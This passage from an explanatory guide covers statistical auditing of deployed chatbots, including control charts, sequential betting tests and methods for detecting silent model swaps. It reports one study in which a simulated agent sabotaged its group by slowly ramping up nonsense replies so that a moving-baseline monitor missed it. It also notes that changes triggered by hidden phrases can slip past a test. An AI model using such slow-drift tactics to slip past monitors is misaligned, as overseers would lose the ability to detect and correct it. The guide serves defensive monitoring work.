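| 4 | 11.2% | 2.4 | 2.2 | 10.27% |
| 5 | 10.7% | 1.4 | 3.1 | 10.36% |
| 6 | 10.9% | 1.8 | 4.4 | 10.47% |
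| 7 | 11.3% | 2.6 | 6.5 | 10.63% |

In week 4, for example, C⁺ grows from 0.3 to 0.3 + 2.4 − 0.5 = 2.2. Both charts give an alarm in week 7, although no single week's score reached the Shewhart limit of 11.5%. The CUSUM also gives a rough date and size for the change. C⁺ was last at zero in week 2, so the rise probably began soon afterwards. To estimate the new level, the auditor divides the final sum by the five weeks in which it was above zero, adds k, and converts back to percentage points: 10 + 0.5 × (6.5/5 + 0.5) = 10.9%.

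The textbook chapter gives average run lengths for all three charts, in standard deviations. For the audit, they translate as follows:

| True error rate | Shewhart | CUSUM | EWMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (no change) | 370 rounds | 465 | 465 |
| 10.25% | 155 | 38 | 40 |
| 10.5% | 44 | 10.4 | 10.4 |
| 11% | 6.3 | 4.0 | 3.7 |
| 11.5% | 2.0 | 2.6 | 2.4 |
| 12% | 1.2 | 2.0 | 1.9 |

The CUSUM detects the half-point rise in about 10 rounds instead of 44, and has fewer false alarms. Lowering its threshold from 5 to 3 would detect the rise in about 6 rounds but give a false alarm about every 59 rounds, close to the one per year that the plan accepts. The Shewhart chart detects large changes slightly faster. Zwetsloot and colleagues support the common recommendation to use it together with a CUSUM or an EWMA. The combination gives more false alarms than either chart alone, at worst about one every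 200 rounds.

However, a half-point rise may not be worth catching. Zwetsloot and colleagues point out that quality engineers call a shift small or large by comparing it with the standard error, which doesn't measure its practical importance. In the audit's plan, the smallest change that matters is from 10% to 15%, and the Shewhart chart signals that at once on the full panel. The CUSUM is more useful for small parts of the panel. For a topic with only ten prompts, a five-point rise is about 1.6 standard deviations, and the Shewhart chart would take roughly 13 rounds to signal it, compared with about 5 for the CUSUM.

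The CUSUM can also help check a repair. If the vendor says it has fixed a fault, the auditor can restart the sums at 2.5, half the threshold, instead of at zero. If the error rate is still one standard deviation too high, the alarm comes after 6.4 rounds on average instead of 10.4. The average interval between false alarms falls only from 465 rounds to 430.

### Many charts at once

An auditor who follows ten topics in three languages has 30 charts. Each gives a false alarm about once every 370 rounds, so together they give one about every 12 rounds. If the auditor responds to each alarm as if there were only one chart, most of the work could go into investigating changes that never happened.

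Wider limits reduce false alarms but miss more real increases. With limits at about 3.4 standard deviations, all 30 charts together would give one false alarm a year. A topic with 40 prompts has a standard deviation of 1.6 points, so its upper limit would be 15.4%. If that topic's error rate rose to 15%, its chart would signal in only about 40% of rounds. The auditor could keep three-standard-deviation limits for the overall error rate and use the wider ones for the topics.

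The limits can also be set by trial. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) runs the CUSUM, the EWMA and three other detectors on several measures of a language model's dialogues. Each detector follows the average of the last 20 turns. Successive averages share 19 of their 20 values, so the textbook run lengths, which assume independent points, don't apply. The study tests a range of thresholds on data with no change and picks the most sensitive one that keeps false alarms within a set rate. In one of its two experiments, that rate is 5% for all the charts combined. An auditor could do something similar by repeatedly shuffling the baseline rounds and counting how often any of the 30 charts gives an alarm.

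### Rare failures

Ordinary control charts work badly for serious failures. If 0.1% of answers are serious failures, a round of 1,200 answers contains 1.2 on average. The usual limits for such a count are 4.5 and a number below zero, so the chart can never signal an improvement. The distribution of small counts is also skewed. Even if the failure rate stayed the same, five or more failures would occur about once in 129 rounds, nearly three times as often as a false alarm on a chart of normally distributed data.

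JMP's *Rare Event Control Charts* (2024) describes two charts for rare events. For a chatbot, a G chart would plot the number of answers between one serious failure and the next, and a T chart would plot the time between them. At a failure rate of 0.1%, the average gap is 1,000 answers. Even if the failure rate hasn't changed, a gap has a 5% chance of being 50 answers or fewer, so one short gap is weak evidence of a change. Two in a row have a 0.24% chance, about the same as a point outside three standard deviations.

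These calculations assume independent failures, which is reasonable for fresh prompts asked once each. On a fixed panel, the same prompt may fail every week, and all three repeats may fail together, so the auditor should count each prompt only the first time it fails.

### Slow drift and moving baselines

A chart that compares each round with the most recent ones can miss a slow rise in the error rate, though some auditors may prefer it because it adapts as the chatbot and its users change. *Your control chart might be hiding a process shift right now* (Dudley and Michelson, 2026) compares a constantly recalculated chart to a thermostat that redefines "comfortable" at every reading while the room gets hotter. Suppose the error rate rises by 0.05 points a week and the auditor compares each round with the average of the previous 20. After two years the error rate is about 15%, but in any week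 it is only half a point above the moving average. The chance of a signal is 2% or 3% a week, and the follow-up test the next day would usually not confirm it. With a fixed baseline, almost every round after the first year would be outside the limits.

Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026), in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, tested control charts on a simulated group of five AI agents running on GPT-4o-mini. The agents exchanged answers to 50 questions and stored what they learned. The correct answers to ten of the questions changed over time. At each step, the researchers reduced the group's behaviour to a single number and plotted it. A chart with a fixed baseline gave repeated false alarms as the agents learned new answers. A chart whose baseline was always the last 200 steps avoided most of them.

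One agent was then set to sabotage the group from step 400 by giving a meaningless fixed phrase, eventually in 75% of its replies. When the rise to 75% took no more than 10 steps, the moving chart gave several alarms in a row. When it took 800 steps, the chart's limits moved along with the group's behaviour, and the chart mostly missed the attack. The other agents' accuracy declined slowly and stayed low.

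Helm and colleagues also prove that a chart with a moving baseline can do no better than chance at detecting a sudden, lasting shift once all the baseline data come from after the shift. In the audit, this would happen 20 rounds after the shift. A CUSUM with a moving baseline has the same weakness. Helm and colleagues conjecture that no monitor can both tolerate every legitimate change and catch every slow attack. Their proofs assume independent data from a stable process, but their own simulations did not produce such data. They also calculated the chart from all the time points together, which a live monitor could not do.

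An auditor with an answer key measures errors, whereas Helm and colleagues measured any change in behaviour. The right answer to a time-stable prompt stays the same, so the auditor has little reason to let the baseline for those prompts move.

### When to reset the baseline

After a confirmed update, the old centre line may no longer describe the chatbot, and every round may fall outside the limits. *Chapter 10 Introducing qicharts2*, from a guide to charting software, allows splitting the chart into separate periods if the shift has lasted and its cause is known. iSixSigma, a website on quality management, gives stricter advice for a process that has got worse. It advises recalculating the limits from data after the change only if the change is permanent and nobody can fix it.

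An outside auditor can't repair a chatbot whose score has declined, but can report the decline and wait for the vendor's response before resetting the chart. If an update raises the error rate from 10% to 13% and the auditor immediately adopts 13% as the new centre line, the chart will look normal again while users keep getting more wrong answers than before the update. It is better to keep the old centre line for public statements and use the new one only to detect the next change.

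Frequent updates make long baselines impractical. Chauvin and colleagues checked 189 endpoints hourly for more than four months and detected about 2.2 changes per endpoint per year at the hosting company Fireworks and 0.8 at Chutes. Many of these changes may have been too small to affect an error rate. But if the auditor restarted the chart after each one, a 20-week baseline at the Fireworks rate would leave, on average, less than four weeks of monitoring before the next change. The auditor can instead keep the old standard deviation and estimate only the new centre line. Four rounds give that line a standard error of 0.25 points, and widening the limits from 1.5 to 1.7 points allows for this uncertainty.

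Replacing prompts also moves the centre line. If the auditor swaps 20 of the 400 prompts every week, differences in difficulty alone typically change the panel's true error rate by about 0.4 points a week. Once the whole panel is new, the total change is typically about 1.7 points. The auditor can remove this effect by running each new prompt through a few trial rounds first, then charting how far the prompts' error rates depart from their earlier values.

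### Public trackers

Xie (2026) argues in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* that keeping a deployed language model trustworthy is a problem of statistical process control. The operator would choose a score, estimate its normal behaviour and monitor it for lasting departures. An alarm could lead to a human review or the suspension of a feature.

A public tracker by MarginLab already does part of this for Claude Code. Every day it gives the assistant 50 programming tasks from a test called SWE-Bench-Pro. According to *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift*, it runs the product's own command-line program without additional software, so the results should be close to what customers get. It treats each task as an independent pass-or-fail trial and publishes the change in the pass rate that would be significant at the 5% level. The threshold is 13.8 percentage points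 for 50 tasks, 4.8 for a week's 350 and 2.3 for 1,400, which takes four weeks. (If the same tasks return every day, this model overstates the noise, just as the p-chart does for the panel.)

With these thresholds, a five-point fall in the pass rate has about an 11% chance of producing a signal on any one day and slightly more than a 50% chance in a weekly total. But daily tests at the 5% level give a false alarm about every 20 days even if the assistant never changes, so a signal on a single day is only about twice as likely after the fall as without it. A CUSUM with k = 0.5 and h = 5 on the same daily results would take about 19 days to detect the fall, with a false alarm about every 465 days.

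## Tests that stay valid however often the auditor looks

An auditor who tests for a change at the 5% level every week, using independent data each time, has a 93% chance (1 − 0.95⁵²) of at least one false alarm in a year if the chatbot never changes. Testing all the answers collected so far each week, instead of only the new ones, lowers the chance to about a third over 52 looks, but the chance keeps rising for as long as the audit continues.

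Researchers in other fields make the same mistake, often without noticing. Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, describe a psychology team that tested about 25 people, then 10 more, then 7, then 5, and checked the result each time. The team's lead author had seen this as a way to save money. An auditor who pays for every answer has the same motive to stop early.

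### Planning the looks in advance

In the 1940s Abraham Wald devised a test that lets the auditor look at the results after every observation. Suppose the auditor asks fresh prompts once each and wants to tell an error rate of 10% from one of 15%. A running ratio starts at 1. A wrong answer is 1.5 times as likely at the higher rate, so it multiplies the ratio by 1.5, and a right answer multiplies it by 0.85/0.90, or about 0.94. If the ratio reaches 16, the auditor concludes that the rate is 15%. If it falls to 0.21, the auditor concludes that the rate is 10%. These limits keep the chance of a false alarm near 5% and the chance of missing the rise near 20%. The auditor has to fix both limits beforehand and stop when the ratio reaches either one, so the test suits a single decision better than an audit that continues every week.

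Another old method spreads a fixed error budget over the planned looks. With 52 looks and a budget of 5%, each weekly test gets about 0.1%. The measured change on the panel then has to exceed 3.3 standard errors instead of 1.96, or 2.3 percentage points instead of 1.4. The budget is used up after a year. An auditor who wants to continue indefinitely can give look number t a share of 1/(t(t + 1)), because these shares add up to 1, but by week 52 the share is only 1/2,756 of the budget.

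### Testing by betting

A newer method treats the test as a series of bets against the hypothesis that nothing has changed. The auditor starts with imaginary wealth of 1 and stakes part of it on each new result. The odds are fair if nothing has changed, so the wealth cannot grow on average. If the chatbot has changed and the auditor bets sensibly, the wealth grows. The test signals a change when the wealth reaches 1/α, where α is the false-alarm probability the auditor accepts. For α = 5%, the threshold is 20.

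Ville's inequality, from 1939, supplies the guarantee. If nothing has changed, the probability that the wealth *ever* reaches 1/α is at most α:

P(W_t ≥ 1/α for some t) ≤ α

A gambler who starts with 1 and stops on reaching 20 still ends with at most 1 on average, because no stopping rule makes fair bets profitable. He can therefore reach 20 at most 5% of the time, since more frequent successes would alone lift his average above 1. For the same reason, the auditor can check the results after every answer, stop early or extend the audit for another year. The auditor must choose each bet before seeing its result and never stake more than the current wealth.

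The wealth in such a test is an e-process, the running measure of evidence that Li's test for a changed judge also uses.

### The bet on the panel

For the public-information audit, the auditor saves the answers from the baseline rounds. Each week, the auditor pairs one new answer to each prompt with one saved answer to the same prompt. A pair counts only if one answer is right and the other is wrong. This happens 6% of the time in a normal week, so about 24 of the 400 pairs count.

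If nothing has changed, the new answer is the wrong one in half of these pairs, however hard the prompt is. The auditor multiplies the wealth by 1.4 when the new answer is wrong and by 0.6 when the saved answer is wrong. The average multiplier is (1.4 + 0.6)/2 = 1, so the bet is fair. After 20 worse and 8 better results, the wealth is 1.4²⁰ × 0.6⁸, or about 14. A 21st worse result brings it to 19.7, just short of the threshold, and a 22nd brings it to about 27.5, so the test signals.

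An ordinary one-sided test planned for exactly 30 such pairs would need only 20 worse results. The sequential test needs two more because it lets the auditor look at any time.

The auditor should use each saved answer only once. Suppose the chatbot gets a prompt right half the time, and the first comparison shows that the saved answer was right. If the auditor reuses that answer, the new answer can only tie or lose, so the bet is no longer fair. A year of weekly comparisons requires 52 saved answers per prompt, and 18 baseline rounds of three repeats would supply 54.

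The multipliers 1.4 and 0.6 are the best choice if 70% of the disagreements go against the new answer. If the share is between 50% and about 60%, the wealth tends to shrink even though the chatbot has got worse. For example, a rise in the error rate from 10% to 10.5% might produce 14 worse and 12 better results a week, which would shrink the wealth. To detect both small and large changes, the auditor can divide the starting wealth among bets with different multipliers and add up the results. A bet with the multipliers reversed would detect improvements.

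### What makes the bet unfair

The guarantee requires exchangeability, which means that if nothing has changed, swapping a saved answer with a new one must leave the probabilities the same. Xie considers this hard to justify for deployed language models, because users adapt to earlier answers, retrieval sources change and tools create feedback. A panel avoids some of these problems because the auditor fixes the prompts and starts a fresh session each time. But a new law or a stricter judge can still make the new answers lose more often, so the auditor should bet only on time-stable prompts and have the current judge score both sets of answers blind. Changes in the web pages the chatbot searches can also cause an alarm.

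Ordinary fluctuations in the whole service also break the guarantee. Suppose 60% of the disagreements go against the new answers in a bad week and 40% in a good one, and the two kinds of week are equally common. The results balance over many weeks, but with 24 disagreements a week, the wealth grows by an average factor of 3.2 per week because the gains in a bad week outweigh the losses in a good one. The auditor can avoid this by betting only once per round, on whether a new round has more errors than a saved one. Even if a winning bet multiplies the wealth by 1.9 and a losing bet multiplies it by 0.1, this test cannot signal before the fifth week.

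### A bet that learns

Richter, He and colleagues (2025), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, bet on whole distributions of scores. Their test sends each prompt to a baseline model and to the current one, and a behaviour score from 0 to 1 rates both answers. In the main experiments the score measured toxicity, using Perspective API, a classifier that estimates what share of readers would find a text toxic. A small neural network, φ, converts each score into a number between −½ and ½, and the test multiplies the wealth by

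(1 + φ(baseline score) − φ(new score)) / exp(ε)

After each batch of prompts, the network trains on all the scores so far to make the wealth grow as fast as possible. This training determines which differences to bet on, and the bet on each batch uses only scores from earlier batches. The tolerance ε permits small changes by setting the largest allowed distance between the two models. This distance is the largest average difference in φ that any network of this type could produce. If it is at most ε, the numerator averages at most 1 + ε, which is never more than exp(ε), so the wealth cannot grow on average.

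Richter and colleagues created models with known changes by training Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B on 50,000 unsafe answers, which removed their safety training, and saving ten altered versions of each. They ran the test 48 times per version with zero tolerance and up to 2,000 prompts. It detected the change in almost 80% of runs even for the versions closest to the original. It needed fewer prompts for more heavily altered versions, often only a few hundred.

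When both sets of answers came from the same unaltered model, the false alarm rate stayed below 5% for all three models, with 24 runs per model and up to 4,000 prompts per run. A conventional test for a difference between two distributions, repeated after every batch, gave false alarms in 8.3% of runs for both Llama and Gemma. That is only two of 24 runs for each model, so Ville's inequality is much better evidence for the guarantee than this comparison.

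The test has two limits that matter to outside auditors. It can miss a change confined to a few unusual prompts, such as those containing a hidden trigger phrase. It also requires answers from the baseline model, which the auditor has to collect in advance because that model may no longer be available after a silent update.

### How much change to tolerate

A test with zero tolerance will eventually detect any difference its score can register, however trivial. Richter and colleagues tried three ways of setting the tolerance. The strictest tolerance, 0.0038, was the distance between Llama and the same model with other sampling settings, such as a higher temperature. At that tolerance, the test always detected five versions of Llama trained on unrelated tasks. The loosest, 0.076, was the distance between Llama and an "uncensored" Llama, and detection rates fell as the tolerance approached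 that value.

For translation, the tolerance was the distance between scores under two prompting styles, one of which included worked examples. With the small Llama, the test still detected a switch to a specialist multilingual model in nearly all runs after 100 prompts. With the 70-billion-parameter Llama, adding examples changed the scores about as much as switching models did, so the tolerance was much wider and the test found no difference in 600 prompts.

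These reference points show how large a distance is, but not whether it matters to users. The estimated distances were also still growing when the available prompts ran out, so the tolerance depends partly on how much data the auditor uses to set it. An auditor who counts errors can instead state the tolerance in percentage points, and should set it well below the smallest change that matters. With a tolerance of 5 points, a rise in the error rate from 10% to 15% would count as no change.

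To allow a rise of 1 point in the panel bet, the auditor draws prompts at random from the whole panel and subtracts 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.004 from every multiplier. The multipliers become 1.396 for a worse result, 0.596 for a better one and 0.996 for a tie. Suppose an update raises the error rate to 15% by breaking 20 prompts that the chatbot always got right. A typical week then has 32 worse and 12 better results:

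| Tolerated rise | Wealth after one typical week | Typical time to reach 20 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 103 | Within the first week |
| 1 point | 21 | End of the first week |
| 2 points | 4.2 | Start of the third week |

A tolerance of 1 point therefore costs little here, and it belongs in the audit's written plan.

With a tolerance, an auditor can also conclude that nothing important has changed, which the absence of an alarm doesn't establish. Zhou, Xie and Liu (2026), in *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates*, run four betting tests at once to decide whether an update improved accuracy, worsened it or left it within the tolerance. They use a model judge to choose which answers people should score. On questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, choosing prompts at random without a judge took 5.4 times as many human scores as their method. Neyman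 allocation, which is efficient for estimating a rate, took 9.5 times as many because it rarely picks prompts on which the judge is confident. A single surprise on such a prompt would carry a huge weight, so the tests have to keep every bet small in case one occurs.

The score also determines which changes the auditor can detect. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) points out that tests for any change in the scores can raise an alarm even when the model makes no new errors. Tests that only check whether answers are right or wrong can miss changes. In *Where Did the Update Go?* (2026), medical training changed a tenth of a model's legal answers, but average accuracy stayed the same, so such tests would have passed the model.

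### Intervals for repeated looks

E-processes are used for testing, and their counterpart for estimation is the confidence sequence. A 95% confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one per look, with a 95% chance that *all* of them contain the true value. The auditor constructs one by running a betting test against every possible value and keeping the values whose tests have not signalled.

A confidence sequence is wider than an ordinary confidence interval, but Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, show that it can stay less than twice as wide over a very large range of sample sizes. The next table applies a standard formula from Ramdas and colleagues to the average error rate on the 400 prompts, treating the weekly rates as normally distributed. The formula has a setting that determines when the sequence is tightest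 relative to the ordinary interval, here around week 10.

| Weeks of data | Ordinary interval | Confidence sequence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ± 0.98 points | ± 1.90 points |
| 10 | ± 0.31 points | ± 0.48 points |
| 52 | ± 0.14 points | ± 0.22 points |

Over a short planned period, dividing an error budget among the looks works about as well as a confidence sequence. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (Xu, 2026) compares the two approaches for monthly checks of a mortgage model. Their intervals had similar widths after 36 looks, but after 240 looks in one setting, the confidence sequence was 27% narrower than the better of two budget rules designed to run forever.

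If the chatbot changes, this interval covers the average error rate since the start, not the current one. After a stable year, that average would change very slowly in response to a sudden drop in the chatbot's accuracy.

### Restarting after a quiet period

The wealth has a similar problem because it shrinks while nothing changes. In a typical week without a change, 12 worse and 12 better results multiply it by 0.12, so after ten such weeks less than a billionth is left. If the error rate then rises to 15%, the wealth grows about a hundredfold a week but still takes six weeks to reach 20. After 50 weeks without a change, it would take 24 weeks.

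The remedy is to start a new bet every week, so that the newest bet has no old losses to recover. *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) adds up the wealth of all the bets started so far, as if the gambler received another unit of money each week. Following only the best bet gives a form of CUSUM. In a demonstration on the Cleveland Cavaliers' basketball results, the method assumed only that no game's margin exceeded 80 points, and it detected the team's improvement during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James had returned.

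Restarting creates many bets, and one will eventually win by luck, so a threshold of 20 no longer limits the chance of ever having a false alarm to 5%. Instead, it ensures that the average run length is at least 20 weeks. The audit plan accepts one false alarm a year, so the threshold should be 52.

Saha and Ramdas (2026), in *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection*, show how to restart and still keep the stricter guarantee. Each new bet starts with a smaller stake than the last, and the stakes never total more than 1. The extra delay grows only with the logarithm of the time before the change. The table compares the methods for a rise to 15% after 50 quiet weeks. Where the stakes shrink, the bet that starts in week t has a stake of 1/(t(t + 1)).

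| Method | Guarantee against false alarms | Typical delay |
|---|---|---|
| One bet from the start, threshold 20 | At most a 5% chance of ever having one | 24 weeks |
| New bet each week, shrinking stakes, threshold 20 | At most a 5% chance of ever having one | 3 weeks |
| New bet each week, equal stakes, threshold 52 | At least 52 weeks to the first one on average | 1 week |
| Shewhart chart, three standard deviations | About 370 weeks between them on average | 1 week |

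The chart does well here, but its average of 370 weeks between false alarms depends on normally distributed scores and an accurate baseline standard deviation. The betting tests don't require either assumption, but they do require the answers to be exchangeable.

A guarantee on only the average run length still allows false alarms to bunch at the beginning, as *A complete characterization of sequential testability and change detectability in i.i.d. models* (2026) notes. For example, a rule that gives a false alarm in week 1 half the time and otherwise in week 103 also averages 52 weeks. The sum of restarted bets limits this bunching, because its chance of a false alarm within the first m weeks is at most m divided by the threshold. With a threshold of 52, the chance of a false alarm in the first four weeks is at most about 8%.

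If an alarm only leads the auditor to repeat the test, a control chart or equal-stakes restarts are fast and good enough. Before publicly accusing a vendor, the auditor can start a new betting test after the alarm, using only new answers and saved answers not yet used, and wait for the new test to reach 20.

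## Detecting that the model behind a service has changed

The charts and tests so far mostly count errors. An auditor can also test whether a service still draws its answers from the same distribution as before, without judging whether they are right. A new model may word every reply differently and still get 10% of the 400 prompts wrong. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2025) found in *Model Equality Testing* that, on programming problems, the distance between two services' answers explained only about 39% of the variation in the difference in their accuracy. Some pairs gave very different answers although both services failed nearly every problem, because one wrote faulty programs and the other wrote nonsense.

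A test for change can't replace an audit of errors, but an auditor can run it every day or even every hour, because it needs no answer key or judge and its prompts can be very short.

OpenAI's API has returned a code called the system fingerprint, which is supposed to identify the configuration that produced an answer. This code changes too often to show when the model has changed, so the auditor has to compare the answers instead. In *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) collected 69,600 of these codes over two months, using the same prompt, settings and account throughout. Each of the six model names they queried returned between 37 and 223 different codes, even though four of the six were pinned versions. No code accompanied more than 19% of the answers under any name. OpenAI now marks the field as deprecated, and its newer interface leaves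 it out.

### Two-sample and permutation tests

A two-sample test measures the distance between a set of earlier answers and a set of current ones, then estimates how often chance alone would produce a distance at least that large.

Suppose the auditor asks an endpoint 50 times to pick a number from 1 to 10, and repeats this a month later.

| | "7" | Any other answer |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 40 | 10 |
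| New | 25 | 25 |

If nothing has changed, the best estimate of the share of 7s is 65 out of 100, so each row should contain about 32.5 sevens and 17.5 other answers. The chi-square statistic adds up (observed − expected)²/expected over the four cells:

2 × 7.5²/32.5 + 2 × 7.5²/17.5 = 9.9

With two rows and two columns, chance produces a value this large with a probability of about 0.002.

A permutation test reaches a similar result without a formula for the distribution. The auditor puts all 100 answers in one pile, shuffles them, deals them into two groups of 50 and records the difference in the number of 7s. After thousands of shuffles, about 3 in 1,000 show a difference of 15 or more, so the p-value is 0.003. The test works for any measure of distance, including ones too complicated for a textbook formula, but it relies on exchangeability, as the betting tests do. If the auditor uses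 several prompts, they have to shuffle the answers to each prompt separately.

Asking for a random number is a good way to detect a changed model because language models are bad at choosing randomly. Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, asked 165 models for random numbers, letters, colours, cities and other items in four languages. When asked in English for a number from 1 to 100, Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time, Claude Sonnet 5 mostly chose 47 and Llama 3.3 mostly chose 53. Each model's pattern of answers was fairly stable, so a shift in that pattern is evidence that something behind the endpoint has changed.

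### Comparing whole answers

Longer answers are harder to compare, because two samples of 50-word texts may not contain a single exact match. Gao and colleagues score the similarity of two answers by counting the positions at which both have the same token. The distance between the old and new samples is then

average similarity within the old sample + average similarity within the new one − 2 × average similarity between them

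In the number probe, a pair of answers scores 1 if they match and 0 otherwise, with all answers other than 7 treated as the same. Two old answers match 68% of the time, two new answers match 50% of the time, and an old and a new answer match 50% of the time. The distance is therefore 0.68 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.50 = 0.18. If the old and new distributions were identical, it would be zero, apart from noise. A permutation test gives the p-value.

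In simulations, Gao and colleagues asked five open models to continue 25 snippets from Wikipedia, with an average of ten answers per snippet. They compared the original models with versions whose outputs carried a hidden watermark, and with quantized versions, which store each weight with fewer digits to save memory. The test's median power was 77.4%. It also detected fine-tuning (further training) on computer code more than half the time, although the prompts were unrelated to code.

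Those tests compared tokens, but APIs often return only text, and the test is weaker when it compares characters. For Llama 3.1 8B, the character-level test still detected a 4-bit version every time, but it detected an 8-bit version only 7% of the time, barely above the 5% false-alarm rate.

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 commercial endpoints that offered Meta's Llama models. Eleven gave answers that didn't match the weights Meta had released. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, while those of Azure, Deepinfra and Together passed every one. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Anyone can download Llama's weights and generate reference answers at any time, but an auditor of ChatGPT can only use answers they saved earlier.

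### Tracking log probabilities

Some APIs return the log probabilities of the most likely tokens along with the answer. These carry far more information than the sampled token. If the probability of "7" falls from 80% to 79%, an auditor would need tens of thousands of answers to detect the change, but could see it almost directly in the log probabilities.

Chauvin and colleagues compare a model's log probabilities on two dates. On each date, they send the single letter "x" ten times, request one token in return, and average each token's log probability over the requests in which it appears. They then take the mean absolute difference between the two sets of averages. A permutation test is necessary because the log probabilities fluctuate slightly with server traffic. An arbitrary letter works as the prompt because fine-tuning and most other modifications alter weights throughout the model,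 which affects the answer to almost any prompt.

The comparison of methods used 290 altered versions of five open models, made by fine-tuning the models, adding noise to their weights or deleting some of the weights. Each method's score was its AUC, the chance that it gives a changed model a higher test statistic than an unchanged one. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect detector would score 1.

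| Method | AUC | Cost of hourly checks for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Log probabilities, one prompt | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model equality testing, 25 prompts | 0.670 | $146 |

The confidence intervals for the overall accuracy of the top two methods overlap, so the difference in cost is much clearer. However, log probabilities were more sensitive to the smallest changes. They reliably revealed the removal of about one weight in a thousand, while the algebra questions worked only when about one in sixteen had been removed, and model equality testing only when about half had. All three methods were poor at detecting LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that changes the weights very little.

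The main drawback of using log probabilities is that auditors often can't get them. Only 23% of the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach through OpenRouter returned them, and consumer chatbots don't display them.

### Prompts on the border between two answers

The same group then developed a method that needs only the text of the answer. It uses what Chauvin and colleagues call border inputs, prompts where the two most likely tokens have almost exactly the same probability.

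The softmax formula shows why these prompts are so sensitive. Suppose two tokens have equal scores, so each has a 50% chance, and an update raises one score by 0.01. At temperature T, the odds in favour of that token become exp(0.01/T) to 1. Its chance rises to only 50.2% at temperature 1, but to 73% at 0.01 and almost 100% at 0.001. If one token had instead led by a full point before the update, it would win practically every time at low temperatures both before and after, and the auditor would see no change. Chauvin and colleagues prove in general that, as the temperature approaches zero, the ratio of signal to noise grows without limit for almost any small change if there is a tie, and shrinks to zero if there isn't.

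Rounding makes exact ties for the most likely token fairly common, though they would otherwise almost never occur, and noise on a busy server then determines which token the model outputs. To find prompts that produce such ties, called border inputs, the auditor sends many one-token prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeps those that get more than one answer. In an early trial, fewer than 1,500 requests were enough to find one for most of the commercial endpoints. The auditor then collects 50 reference answers to each of five border inputs. In each later check, the auditor collects three new answers per prompt and compares how often each answer appears with its frequency in the reference set.

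When a model is equally likely to give either of two answers, three samples will all match a quarter of the time, so a single check on one prompt is weak evidence. With results averaged over five prompts, the method detected altered versions of nine open models with an AUC of 0.9, and hourly checks cost $2.20 a year. The best competing method that used only text reached 0.61 at the same cost.

Chauvin and colleagues searched for border inputs on 131 commercial endpoints and found at least one on 78% of them. The search failed on two endpoints that hide the model's reasoning, because the auditor cannot see the first token the model writes. Border inputs are specific to a model, so after a real change the auditor may have to search for new ones.

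### Fingerprints from simple choices

A finite-choice fingerprint extends the number probe to several questions. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) designed one in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* for customers of relays, which resell access to other companies' models and could substitute a cheaper one. The model answers five questions, two in Chinese and three in English, by choosing from a short list for each. The reference fingerprint contains 1,000 answers to each question. The auditor collects 50 new answers to each, 250 in total, and compares them with the reference using a chi-square test for each question.

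They combine the five p-values with the Cauchy combination test:

T = average of tan(π × (½ − p))

combined p = ½ − arctan(T)/π

The tangent turns a small p-value into a very large number, so one revealing question can outweigh several uninformative ones. If one question has a p-value of 0.002 and the other four have 0.5, the combined p-value is 0.01. A plain average of the five p-values would be 0.40, too high to reveal the change.

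Miao and colleagues tested all 240 ways of advertising one of 16 recent models and serving another, running 1,000 audits of each. The hardest substitution to detect was Tencent's Hy3 served as GLM-5.3, and even there the average p-value was about 0.005. The test also distinguished models of the same family, such as Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5. An audit cost between $0.003 and $0.048 for the four models they priced, and a reference fingerprint cost at most $0.96.

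Bruckner found higher error rates with a similar method. When the alarm threshold was set so that false alarms and misses were equally common, both rates were 7.3% with all 40 combinations of task and language, 10.6% with eight combinations (about 120 requests), and 23.3% with one. Sample size probably explains part of the difference between the studies, because Bruckner compared sets of at most 15 answers per question. Both studies tested whether one model could be mistaken for another, and switching models is a bigger change than most updates. Neither shows how well simple choices would reveal a modest round of fine-tuning.

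The fingerprints also depend on the model's instructions and sampling settings. Miao and colleagues changed these in 26 ways while keeping the model the same. DeepSeek Flash failed the audit at least 99% of the time after moderate changes, such as an instruction to answer directly. Claude Sonnet 5.5 was much less sensitive, failing at most 31% of audits after minor changes. These failures would be false alarms for someone checking a relay for fraud, but they may be useful to an outside auditor of a chatbot, because hidden instructions are part of the product.

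### Tests in a space of meaning

All the methods described so far can react to a change that no reader would care about. "The deadline is October 5" and "You have until October 5" mean the same thing but have few tokens in the same position. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) therefore compares answers by meaning. Like the 2024 election study, it uses an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning.

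One test calculates how similar the old answers are to one another and how similar they are to the new answers. The test statistic is the distance between these two sets of similarity scores. Each permutation has to shuffle the answers between the old and new groups and recalculate the scores. Shuffling the scores themselves would be wrong because each answer contributes to many of them.

If the test finds no difference, it means only that no shift in meaning was detectable with that embedding. In one example, Rauba and colleagues compared GPT-4's answers with those of several other models, and only two of the models differed significantly. The others are not interchangeable with GPT-4 either, so the test probably had too few answers to tell them apart. Rauba and colleagues describe their work as conceptual and report that the results depend on the choice of embedding. An embedding may also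 place "October 5" and "October 6" very close together, which is a serious weakness in an audit of deadlines.

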